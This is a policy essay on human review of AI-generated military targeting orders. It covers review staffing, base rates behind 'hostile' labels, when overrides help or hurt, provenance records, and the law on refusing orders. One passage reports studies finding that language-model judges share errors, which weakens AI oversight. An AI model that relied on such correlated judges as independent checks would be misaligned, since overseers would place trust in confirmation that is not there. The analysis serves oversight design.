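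A missile's speed limits how long an air-defence crew has to decide, but a shortage of time to review planned strikes is mostly a result of decisions about staffing and pace. Reviewing 1,000 targets, roughly the number struck on the first day of the Iran war, for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours. Seven people could do it in 24 hours without a break, or 14 people in 12-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per target, the time one Israeli officer described for Lavender, one person could finish in under six hours. Even a two-hour review of every target in the same 24 hours would need only about 84 people working at any one time, and they could start before the war because some targets sit in databases for years.

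*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output where errors have severe consequences, describes the staffing problem similarly. If V is the number of outputs, L the time a proper review takes and C the reviewer time available, review keeps up only while V × L is no greater than C. Beyond that, reviewers have to spend less time on each item. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners who were given fewer hours per application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

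Rushed review can also make a target list look more accurate than it is. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 targets are wrong. Careful reviewers who catch 80 percent of the mistakes report 16 and miss four, while hurried reviewers who catch 20 percent report four and miss 16. If review went from careful to hurried, a commander who saw only the reported mistakes would think the list had improved.

### What a "hostile" label is worth

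An operator cannot tell from a classifier's accuracy how likely a particular label is to be right. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) illustrates this with a commander assessing a radar targeting algorithm. The algorithm's detection rate is the probability that it will direct fire at enemy aircraft if any are present. An operator who sees a "hostile" label needs to know the probability that the object is an enemy.

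The answer depends on the base rate, meaning how common enemies are among everything the radar sees. Take the ratio of 4,000 friendly sorties to each enemy missile from the 2003 Iraq war, and imagine a classifier that detects 99 percent of hostile objects and mislabels only 0.1 percent of friendly ones. Among 100 hostile and 400,000 friendly objects, it correctly labels 99 as hostile and wrongly labels 400. Bayes' rule, which combines the base rate with the classifier's error rates, gives the chance that a "hostile" label is right:

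P(hostile | label) = (0.99 × 1) / (0.99 × 1 + 0.001 × 4,000) ≈ 20%.

This classifier labels 99.9 percent of all objects correctly, yet four out of five of its "hostile" labels are wrong. The four-in-five figure is not an estimate for Patriot, which mostly engaged real missiles in that war.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. The same label would be right 91 percent of the time with 100 friendly objects for each hostile one, but only about 2 percent of the time with 40,000. The Ministry of Defence's criticism that Patriot's criteria ignored the known Iraqi threat is partly a point about base rates. If an enemy has no anti-radiation missiles, every label identifying an object as one is false, however good the classifier is.

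### A second source that can disagree

Suppose an operator checks each "hostile" label against a separate source of evidence that correctly identifies 95 percent of hostile objects and misidentifies 5 percent of friendly ones as hostile. If its errors are independent of the classifier's, the check confirms 94 of the 99 correct labels and only 20 of the 400 wrong ones. About 82 percent of the confirmed labels are then correct, but the check also wrongly clears five real threats.

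The improvement shrinks quickly if the second source tends to make the same mistakes as the first. In this table, the check repeats some of the classifier's false alarms and judges the rest independently.

| How far the check repeats the classifier | Hostile objects confirmed | Friendly objects confirmed | Chance that a confirmed label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 94 | 20 | 82% |
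| Repeats one false alarm in ten | 94 | 58 | 62% |
| Repeats half of the false alarms | 94 | 210 | 31% |
| Repeats every output | 99 | 400 | 20% |

The Patriot crew's IFF query to the Tornado belongs near the bottom of the table because the missing reply had already contributed to the missile label. The wider air picture, which the crew lacked, would have been closer to the top because it could have shown where friendly aircraft were flying.

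Two judges who work separately can still make the same errors. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used 10 existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They combined an AI system's judgement with that of a person who had not seen it, and when the two disagreed, they used a second unaided person as a tie-breaker. When the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time. Automation bias cannot explain this, because the tie-breakers never saw the AI's answer. Some cases probably mislead both people and machines.

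A second AI system may be an even weaker check. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as judges of text and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. With k judges and an average correlation r, the number of effectively independent votes is about k / (1 + (k − 1)r), which gives 2.2 here. All nine were wrong together on 5.1 percent of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that the dependence was stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable.

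These were text tasks, so the figures do not carry over to radar tracks or targets. But if a headquarters had several language models approve a target, it would have much less confirmation than the number of approvals suggests.

### How certain the operator must be

Whether 20 percent is enough to justify firing depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the object is hostile, F the cost of shooting a friend and M the cost of missing an enemy. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and holding fire has an expected cost of pM. Firing is the less costly choice when pM > (1 − p)F, which means when p exceeds

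p* = F / (F + M).

If shooting a friend and failing to shoot an enemy are equally bad, firing is justified only when the probability that the target is an enemy is above 50 percent. At 20 percent, firing is justified only if failing to shoot an enemy is more than about four times as bad as shooting a friend.

The same formula shows when a check is worth making. In the example, when the independent check confirms a label, the label is right 82 percent of the time. An object that the check clears still has a 1.3 percent chance of being hostile.

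| Cost of missing an enemy, relative to shooting a friend | Best choice without a check | What the check changes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.2 times | Hold fire | Nothing |
| 0.2 to 4 times | Hold fire | Fire if it confirms the label |
| 4 to 77 times | Fire | Hold fire if it clears the object |
| More than 77 times | Fire | Nothing |

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, reached the same conclusion about medical tests. A doctor should order a test only if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should not treat the patient whatever the test might show, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing.

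For Patriot, Bertuccelli suggested that failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths and hitting a friendly aircraft to fewer than ten. Even 1,000 deaths against ten is a ratio of 100, which puts the threshold at about 1 percent, as in the last row of the table. Bertuccelli wondered why crews did not seem to become more cautious after false alarms. If they accepted those stakes, firing on a doubtful label was the rational choice, and only a much better check would change it.

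Those stakes suit a ballistic missile heading for a crowded base, perhaps with a chemical warhead, which the Defense Science Board says was a real concern in 2003. They fit the Tornado case less well, because an anti-radiation missile would have threatened the battery's radar and the soldiers near it, and losing the radar could have exposed the troops it protected. If that harm was about as bad as killing two allied airmen, a label with a 20 percent chance of being right fell far short of the threshold.

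Some philosophers and lawyers reject this kind of balancing. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, points out that it would sometimes permit soldiers to kill people who are probably civilians if the expected military gain was large enough. Haque would forbid an intentional attack unless the soldier reasonably believes the target is a combatant. The consequences of error could raise the required certainty above that minimum but not lower it. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) sets the minimum at the preponderance of the evidence, ordinarily understood as more likely than not. A 20 percent label would fail that test however large M was, and an 82 percent label would pass. *In Dubious Battle*, by contrast, criticizes thresholds and treats killing under uncertainty as part of a general theory of decisions.

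The case for a minimum is strong in planned strikes, where waiting often does little harm and a planner can justify almost any target by exaggerating the danger it poses. A minimum is harder to accept for a crew defending a city, because it would require them to let through an object with a one-in-five chance of carrying a chemical warhead.

### When an override makes things worse

An operator with the authority to stop wrong orders may also stop correct ones. Suppose a machine is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and an operator overrides 30 of its 50 mistakes but also 38 of its 950 correct outputs, or 4 percent. The total number of errors rises from 50 to 58. To avoid increasing the total, the operator could reject at most 30 correct outputs, or about 3 percent. The operator might still do good overall if the two kinds of error differ in severity, for example by preventing 30 deaths while causing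 38 short delays.

Evidence from other fields suggests that harmful overrides are common. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's advice on whom to release before trial. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look worse just for being more lenient. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of them did worse than it would have, and nearly 70 percent did no better than chance.

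The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode it about as often, but they seem to have made better use of relevant information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances. The less successful judges also overreacted to vivid events, and detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a violent offence while on release. Air-defence crews could make a similar mistake after a recent attack or a friendly-fire accident.

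Adding a person to an AI system tends to improve results when people are better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI is better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments. Where people outperformed the AI, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better on average than people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments it describes, people identified birds with 81 percent accuracy and an AI system with 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent and the AI 73 percent, and together they scored 69 percent. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated update covering generative AI, also found that combinations did worse on average than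 the better of the two alone.

An operator who is less accurate than the classifier should still sometimes override it. The operator in the Bayes example has 50 times the classifier's false-alarm rate. Yet if the operator may only cancel "hostile" labels, the check saves 380 friendly aircraft and lets through five threats. If the same operator could also order fire on objects that the classifier had called friendly, they would target nearly 20,000 friendly aircraft to catch the one threat it had missed. An override that starts an attack therefore needs much stronger evidence than one that stops an attack.

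The procedure with the higher average accuracy can also be the wrong choice. The tie-breaking method that Berger and colleagues tested was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than showing people the AI's advice, because the AI was right 77 percent of the time and tie-breakers often confirmed its correct answers. But tie-breaking was worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. People who had reached the right answer before seeing wrong advice kept it 80 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the tie-breakers. Where most "hostile" labels are false, showing people the AI's advice could therefore be safer, despite its lower average accuracy.

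### How much influence the operator has

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, calculated how much a person supervising an automated weapon affects what it does. Their measure is the share of uncertainty about the final action that remains once the machine's classification is known. It is 0 if the classification always predicts the action and 1 if the classification doesn't help predict it. When the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, this share fell below 20 percent, even though the person made every final decision.

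This was a best case, because Douer and Meyer assumed a rational operator who knew how reliable the machine was, observed something the machine did not, and had no time limit. Under those assumptions, it made no difference whether the operator had to approve each shot or could only stop it. The time budget shows why this does not hold in air defence. Low influence is not always bad, since an operator with a very good machine and little information of their own should agree with it nearly every time.

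Taken together, these calculations suggest that questioning a machine-generated order can improve the outcome when four conditions hold:

- The operator can finish the check before the last moment at which the shot or strike can be stopped.
- The check draws on evidence that does not share the machine's errors.
- At least one possible result would move the probability across the firing threshold.
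- For this type of output, the harm that overrides prevent is greater than the harm they cause.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (an adequate understanding of the system and situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The model covers only the first two, so it leaves out an operator who has the time and evidence but is exhausted or afraid to contradict a superior.

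### What the model leaves out

The ratio of 4,000 to 1 is an average over a whole war, but the odds for a single track depend on where it is. A track on a published return route to a friendly airfield is much less likely to be hostile than one rising from a known launch site. Intelligence can improve or distort the starting estimate. The crew of Gettysburg came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. If that had been true, every approaching object would have been an enemy or a stray, and a "hostile" label from even a poor classifier would have been credible.

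Error rates also change with conditions. A classifier that mislabels 0.1 percent of friendly aircraft overall may mislabel a far larger share of those that have a broken transponder and are descending towards a battery. False alarms can also cluster when radars interfere with one another, so several labels in a row may reflect a single fault. How often a trained crew in combat would catch a mistake is just as uncertain.

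*Why better operators receive worse warnings* shows that skilled operators prevent many of the events that should set off an alarm, so a larger share of the alarms they receive are false. In air defence, if fighter pilots and other units stop most enemy aircraft early, a battery behind them will see mainly friendly ones. Its "hostile" labels would then be less trustworthy than at the start of the war, even though the software had not changed.

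## What a traceable order must carry

An order's provenance is the traceable record of its data and their dates, the software that processed the data, and the people who approved the result. Without it, an operator cannot tell how old the evidence is, whether the sensor that collected it was working, or whether a second source is independent of the machine's answer.

Several U.S. senators proposed bills in 2026 that would make the military keep such records. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a review of the bills on the law and policy site Just Security, says they give comparatively little guidance on what the records must contain. Past failures show much of what is needed. In most of them, a fact that might have stopped the order existed somewhere but never reached the person deciding.

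### Nine fields and the failures behind them

| Field | Contents | A failure that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Source data and dates | Each image, signal or database entry, and when a sensor or person collected it | At Minab, an outdated entry still listed the school as a military site |
| Sensor health | Whether each sensor and data link worked, and when anyone last tested it | On Gettysburg, the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was failing |
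| Software and model version | The exact version, its settings and its known faults | In 2003, Patriot units in Kuwait had not heard about false missile tracks in Jordan |
| Transformations | Every step from raw observation to conclusion | In Kabul in 2021, a U.S. drone strike killed an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into a car |
| Uncertainty | The error rate for this kind of object in these conditions | Officers said that about one in ten of Lavender's outputs was wrong |
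| Independent checks | Which confirmations came from separate sources | Several Patriot units seemed to confirm one false missile before the F/A-18 shootdown |
| Machine-written parts | Which findings and sentences came from software | Officers preparing to board the Chinese ship apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified its cargo |
| Approvals | Who approved each step, and what evidence they looked at | The commander who cleared Vincennes to engage could not check the F-14 report |
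| Expiry | When the order lapses unless someone renews it | Patriot would probably have relabelled the Tornado if the crew had waited |

The Kabul strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, according to Just Security. A record of transformations would have separated the observation that someone was putting containers into a car from the conclusion that this person was a threat. A reviewer could then have asked what else the containers might be.

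The most important date is when a camera or sensor captured the data. A database may show only when someone last edited the entry, so an analyst who corrects a spelling mistake can make a ten-year-old image look current.

An average error rate can mislead in a similar way. According to Just Security, Maven's early accuracy in identifying tanks was 60 percent but dropped to 30 percent in snow, so a planner working in winter needs the 30 percent figure.

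"Maven" is also too vague an entry for the software field, because the system has run language models from more than one company. Claude was part of it early in the Iran war. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer declared in a June 2026 court filing that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. If one of these models had a serious fault, the military would need to know which nominations it had been used for.

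For the expiry field, a simple rule is that an order should lapse as soon as any evidence it depends on becomes too old. If a sensor collected input i at time tᵢ, and that kind of evidence stays reliable for a period Lᵢ, then

expiry = the earliest value of tᵢ + Lᵢ.

A radar label might remain valid for ten seconds and an image of a building for 30 days. Reprocessing an old image today does not change tᵢ, the time the image was taken, so it does not make the order more current.

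### The record as a graph

A traceable order must link each conclusion to its source, which a flat list of sources would not do. The W3C, which sets technical standards for the web, has a general model for recording such links, called PROV. *PROV-DM* builds a record from entities (things such as an image or a report), activities that use and produce them, and agents responsible for the activities. The links can show, for example, that an activity used an image and generated a report.

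*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) gives the example of a blogger, Betty, who spots a likely error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She follows the links back from the chart to data grouped by region, and from there to the government dataset and list of regions used to group it. Derek, who worked for a chart company, grouped the data and drew the chart. Betty now has three places to look for the error and a person to ask.

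A target nomination would have the same structure. An identification step takes an image and produces a label, and a drafting step uses the label to produce the nomination. In PROV, an agent can be software as well as a person or an organisation, so the record can list a model as responsible for a step. The record should then also link the model to the office that chose to run it, since nobody can question a model about its judgement or hold it to account.

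A program can use the graph to run one test of independence quickly. Let A(x) be everything upstream of a confirmation x. If A(x) and A(y) have an item in common, the two confirmations share a source. Confirmations with no upstream item in common can still be dependent. Two radars have separate entries in the graph, but if Postol's guess about 2003 is right, they can create the same false track by interfering with each other.

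PROV can also treat each version of a changing document as a separate entity. This matters for target databases because staff will correct a bad entry after a strike, and investigators need the version the planners saw.

### Keeping the record attached

A record is of little use if it is lost when someone copies the order into another system. NATO has standards for a closely related problem, keeping secrecy markings attached to data. Under NATO standardisation agreement (STANAG) 4774, each item carries a confidentiality label in a fixed format. Isode (2026), a software vendor, explains that a program compares this label with the user's clearance before giving access. The label does not indicate whether the item is true.

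STANAG 4778 covers how metadata is attached to information, which engineers call binding. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) gives the standard's aim as consistent binding throughout the life of the information and across different organisations. The standard applies to metadata in general, so armed forces could use it to bind a provenance record as well as a secrecy label. According to NATO, a third standard, STANAG 5636, sets out common descriptive fields that help people find data.

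The strongest bindings use cryptography. NATO's *SDoT Labelling Service 2*, a catalogue entry, describes an existing product that creates and verifies cryptographically bound labels. The usual method starts with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash. The sender signs the hash with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with the private key and that the file has not changed since.

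A tamper-evident log extends this to a whole history. Each entry's hash covers the new record and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

If someone alters an old record, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so a separate organisation should hold regular copies of the latest hash. Even then, the log can only protect what somebody recorded, and in 2003 none of the Patriot battalion's data recorders was working.

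An analyst could still paste a chatbot's answer into a blank report, as apparently happened with the Chinese ship. But the report would arrive without a record of its sources, and the receiving system could hold it back until the analyst supplied one.

### A nomination with and without its record

In this invented example, a targeting program nominates a building called Site 14. The left-hand column shows everything a commander would see without a provenance record. The depot label was correct nine years ago, and the other entries are accurate today.

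| In the nomination | In the provenance record |
|---|---|
| Military vehicle depot | The label rests on an image from nine years ago |
| Database entry updated in March | An editor changed the format of the coordinates and looked at no new image |
| Model confidence 94 percent | Developers tested the model only on images less than a year old |
| Two sources agree | Both used the same nine-year-old image |
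| Approved by an analyst | The analyst checked the location and the wording |

Only the right-hand column gives the commander a particular reason to hesitate. A commander who read it carefully would probably ask for a new image, but a busy one might not. A constant reminder to verify did not help the students in Skitka's experiments, so a rule that returns the nomination automatically would be safer than another warning.

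The rule could require three things before a nomination reaches the commander:

- The newest image showing what the building is used for is no more than 30 days old.
- At least two sources with no common ancestor support that use.
- No required field is blank.

Site 14 fails the first two. The program returns it to an image analyst to check whether the building is still a vehicle depot. If a new image shows market stalls in the yard, the analyst withdraws the nomination and corrects the database. If the image shows military trucks and a separate source agrees, the nomination goes forward with a new expiry date.

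The 30-day limit is arbitrary, and a sensible one would depend on how quickly a place can change. More importantly, the rule tests the evidence rather than the model's confidence. One of the Senate bills would require additional human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs, according to Just Security. That requirement could easily miss Site 14, because the model was 94 percent confident and nothing about its output looked strange.

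The extra work seems manageable. If the rule returned 200 of 1,000 nominations for ten-minute checks, the checks would take about 33 hours, which three analysts could cover in one 12-hour shift. Checking all 1,000 would take five times as long. Getting new images would add delay, and some real targets might move in the meantime.

The rule also depends on what the record links. A provenance graph would have missed the analyst's note about Minab, because the tool that held it was not connected to the target database. Every tool would need to use the same identifier for a building, so that a note in one tool appeared wherever someone nominated that building as a target.

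### What operators can use and what investigators need

Investigators need nearly everything, including the inputs, the software versions, what each person had on screen and which buttons they pressed. Where the record has gaps, they must rely on memory, as they did for three officers on Vincennes.

An operator can use far less. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), a Small Wars Journal commentary by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, proposes that displays show when sensors last updated, which allies' sources contributed, which signatures remain unverified and when anyone last checked the model's training data against current conditions. Ruzic would also put an error band beside each confidence score, as in "92% confident with ±15% calibration error". A planner with an hour could use most of this, but a Patriot crew with a minute could not. The crew would also have to work out what the error band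 meant, since 15 points above 92 is more than 100 percent.

A better test is whether a fact could change the decision in the time available. Two facts could have changed the decision of the crew that fired on the Tornado: the missile label already took the missing IFF reply into account, and the battery had no outside picture of friendly aircraft. On Gettysburg, the most useful fact was that IFF was unreliable that night. For Site 14, it is the age of the image.

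Showing only the problems keeps a display short, but if a blank space can mean either "working" or "nobody has tested it", operators will tend to assume it means "working". The display should therefore mark untested sensors as untested.

### Where a record can mislead

A signature shows which key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but a false statement can have a valid signature. Every person who handled the Minab entry could have signed it properly. Signatures might make a false entry more persuasive, if busy reviewers took "verified" to mean that someone had checked the building.

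Recording more information also takes more work. Software can capture most of the fields automatically, such as times, versions and inputs, but people have to supply others, especially what an approver looked at. Someone who must complete a form hundreds of times a day will soon enter the same answer every time. It would be more reliable for the system to log which images the approver opened and for how long, although an open image doesn't prove that anyone studied it.

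Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing, as the coloured maps did for radiologists, so the record should contain facts that a person can check and leave out arguments for the conclusion. Even facts can mislead when many of them share a source. Ten reports derived from one intercepted call look like strong support, so a display should count separate origins rather than documents.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the person approving a strike may lack the clearance to see a source, so the record they receive is incomplete. One remedy is to hide the source's identity but release a few facts about it, such as its age, its general type and whether it is independent of the others. Someone with the right clearance would have to confirm these facts. Even a date can sometimes identify an informant, if only one could have been present that day. The approver should then at least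 see that a field is missing.

Software may soon take over some decisions about what to classify. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the Pentagon hopes AI will fix the "dysfunction" of its outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying information. Faster declassification could supply some of the missing information. But a model's secrecy label is itself a machine output, and a mistaken one could hide a fact an operator needs.

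When a language model is asked for its reasons, it generates an explanation in the same way as it generated the answer, so the explanation may not describe what produced the answer. The record should therefore preserve the model's instructions, the documents it retrieved, its version and the full text of its reply. Investigators can then rerun the model many times without a particular document. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on that document, whatever reasons the model gave. This only works if the military keeps old versions of the model after replacing them.

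### What current policy requires

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that it should be "traceable". Broadly, this means that the relevant personnel should understand the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. The principle covers how the military develops and fields a system, but does not require a record with each output.

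The principle's present status is unclear. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set its current AI strategy in a memo that neither repeats nor withdraws the principle. Under "responsible AI", the memo rejects models with "ideological 'tuning'" and usage policies that limit lawful military applications. It also requires the chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. An official could read that requirement as leaving the traceability principle in force, since nothing in the memo contradicts it, or as a reason to give the principle little weight.

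Defense One (2026) takes the harsher view that the strategy counts responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" to eliminate. The memo's list of blockers is narrower, but it includes obstacles in testing, evaluation and certification. Their inclusion could matter more for traceability than the change of definition, because testers are best placed to find out whether a system keeps usable records. The memo also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

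It also requires the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The software behind a recommendation could then change every few weeks, with little time to test each version, making the recommendation harder to trace. But every service must also maintain catalogues of its data and system interfaces, which a provenance record could draw on.

Shortly before the memo appeared, Ruzic argued that the Pentagon's earlier responsible-AI strategy already called for documenting the sources of training data but was not enforced through contracts. Existing law does not fill the gap. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the defence act for fiscal 2026 includes a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models. Tech Policy Press describes a requirement for intelligence agencies to track the performance of their AI, including its transparency and accountability, but calls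 the framework "threadbare" compared with the 2024 White House guidance. These provisions cover a model's general performance, which would not help a reviewer trace one nomination.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, focuses on weapons that select and engage targets. A bill before Congress, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would extend the policy to AI that supports or materially influences decisions about using force, and would require rules on auditability. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that this covers planning, target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that it would be a "big change". He said that human planning staffs have checks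 and balances because many specialists take part, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached a decision. A provenance record would restore some visibility by showing the inputs and the steps, even if the model's inner workings remain obscure.

Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules on 10 June while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The rules include a repository of failures. Two separate bills go further on records. Senator Mark Kelly's would require the military to retain records of targeting decisions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require audit mechanisms for "high-consequence" AI, defined to include intelligence support to lethal targeting and decision support in time-sensitive operations.

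By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate text was still the committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers usually pass a compromise in December or January. If the House provision survives, the Pentagon will have to write the traceability rules itself. It could satisfy them with a log that investigators open after a strike but operators never see.

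## What override authority requires in rules, training and equipment

An officer who can see that a target's only image is nine years old still needs the power to stop the strike. Override authority is the recognised right to stop or refuse a machine-generated order, with the time, information and controls needed to use it. Armed forces usually grant the right but often don't provide everything an officer needs to exercise it.

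### What an operator needs in order to refuse

If several people may stop an engagement, each can wait for someone else to do it. That may help explain why the Gettysburg strike group's staff stayed silent for five minutes in 2024. The duty list for each watch should therefore name one person to make the final decision, and a deputy.

Everyone else can still be allowed to call a pause. On U.S. Army firing ranges, anyone who sees a danger may call a cease-fire. In combat a pause can get people killed, so it needs a time limit, perhaps ten seconds in air defence and an hour for a planned strike, after which the named person must decide. A way to put a hold on the database entry might have been enough for the analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019, without any authority to cancel a strike.

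The stop control must do what its user expects, unlike the launcher standby setting in the F/A-18 case. Targeting software has a similar weakness if it lets an officer withdraw a target nomination from one list while another headquarters keeps a copy. A hold must reach every copy, and the officer needs confirmation that it has.

Time for review and independent evidence have to be arranged before the order arrives. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander with 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by a partner country's AI system. The commander's legal officer gets 30 of those seconds. One of the article's proposed procedures has the legal officer work through five questions, which would leave six seconds for each. The first is whether the unit's own evidence, independent of the AI, shows a lawful target. Nobody can establish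 that in six seconds unless someone has already gathered the evidence.

The article also proposes requiring a second approver for riskier strikes and flagging recommendations from models with doubtful training data. The flag would change the paperwork and the later review but would not stop the strike, so it would help investigators more than the commander.

Commanders also have to decide in advance what happens if the link to the operator fails. Under management by exception, an enemy who jams the link removes the human veto while the system keeps firing. Jamming a system under management by consent stops it from firing, which may be what the enemy wants. For a planned strike, the safe default is nearly always to hold fire, because the target can usually wait. An air-defence commander might let a cut-off battery fire at tracks on a ballistic path towards a defended area but require it to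 hold fire on everything else. The false track in the F/A-18 case would have fit that rule too, so even a careful default leaves some risk.

Finally, operators need practice in refusing, and protection from punishment when they refuse for good reasons. Small weaknesses add up because an operator needs most of these things at once. If a named decision-maker, a working control, enough time, independent evidence, practice and protection were each present 90 percent of the time, independently of one another, all six would be present together only 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶).

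### Obedience and mistaken orders

Soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse clearly criminal ones. In the United States, Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it a crime to wilfully disobey a superior officer's lawful command, and in wartime the maximum penalty is death. Under the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, service members may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and they disobey it at their peril. They may not infer this about a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Soldiers who carry out an illegal order have a defence unless they knew it was illegal or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The statute of the International Criminal Court has a similar rule for war crimes.

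These rules work best for obviously unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A mistaken machine-generated order usually looks lawful but depends on a factual error. In the invented example of Site 14, an order to strike a vehicle depot would be lawful if the building were still a depot. An officer who knows it is now a market has strong grounds to refuse. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Britain and Australia but not the United States, requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

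An officer who has noticed only that the image is old is in a weaker position, because the order may well be lawful and honest doubt may not excuse disobeying a lawful order. Commanders can remove much of this risk by writing the condition into the order: "Strike Site 14 if an image less than 30 days old shows military use; otherwise hold and report." An officer who holds because there is no recent image is then obeying the order.

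The rules also need to protect a crew that doubts a real missile and holds fire, even though people may die as a result. Investigators will know things the crew did not, so they should judge the crew by what it could see and what the Army had taught it. Central Command applied roughly that test when it cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado. Crews that hesitate need the same assurance, or firing will always be safer for their careers. They need protection from informal punishment as well as formal charges, since a superior can respond to a refusal with a poor evaluation or a worse posting.

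### Whether a machine can give an order

In military law, an order comes from a person with authority over the recipient. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", so software cannot be part of it. A machine-generated order therefore has legal force only if a commander adopts it, in advance through a standing rule or afterwards by approving it.

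How freely a recipient can reject a machine's output depends on the kind of output. A "hostile" label does not bind the crew by itself, but a standing order may require them to act on it. A staff officer can decline a recommendation without disobeying anyone, unless a superior has told the staff to follow the software's advice. Carelessly ignoring the advice could then count as dereliction of duty, which is a separate offence from disobedience. Once an officer issues a tasking that software drafted, it binds the recipients as fully as one the officer wrote, even if the officer barely read it. An operator who halts an automatic engagement disobeys an order only if a commander has ordered the crew not to interfere.

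The law is least clear when software sends taskings by itself under a general permission. The recipient could argue that no person gave the order, and the commander could reply that switching on the software amounted to giving it. Courts do not seem to have settled the question. Militaries could avoid it by requiring every tasking to name the officer who adopted it. The recipient would then also know whom to question.

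### Blame without control

A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for using AI lawfully "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that under this kind of arrangement, the nearest human can take the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

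Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, an indicator light led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. On Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. In both cases, much of the early attention went to the operators' mistakes.

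The argument fits the Army board's recommendation to reprimand the Patriot tactical director, but not Central Command's decision against any discipline. After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy faulted the fleet commander as well as the captain. Blame does not always fall on the person at the console, and sometimes it falls on nobody. When that happens, the designers and senior commanders have no more reason to change anything than if the operator had taken all the blame.

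A stop button can worsen the problem Elish describes, in which operators are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Investigators who would otherwise have to ask why the software chose the target can instead ask why the operator did not press the button. If the operator had 20 seconds to decide and no evidence besides the software's output, the button added hardly any control but made the operator easier to blame.

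### What national rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot. It permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon official's statement to NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" is therefore misleading.

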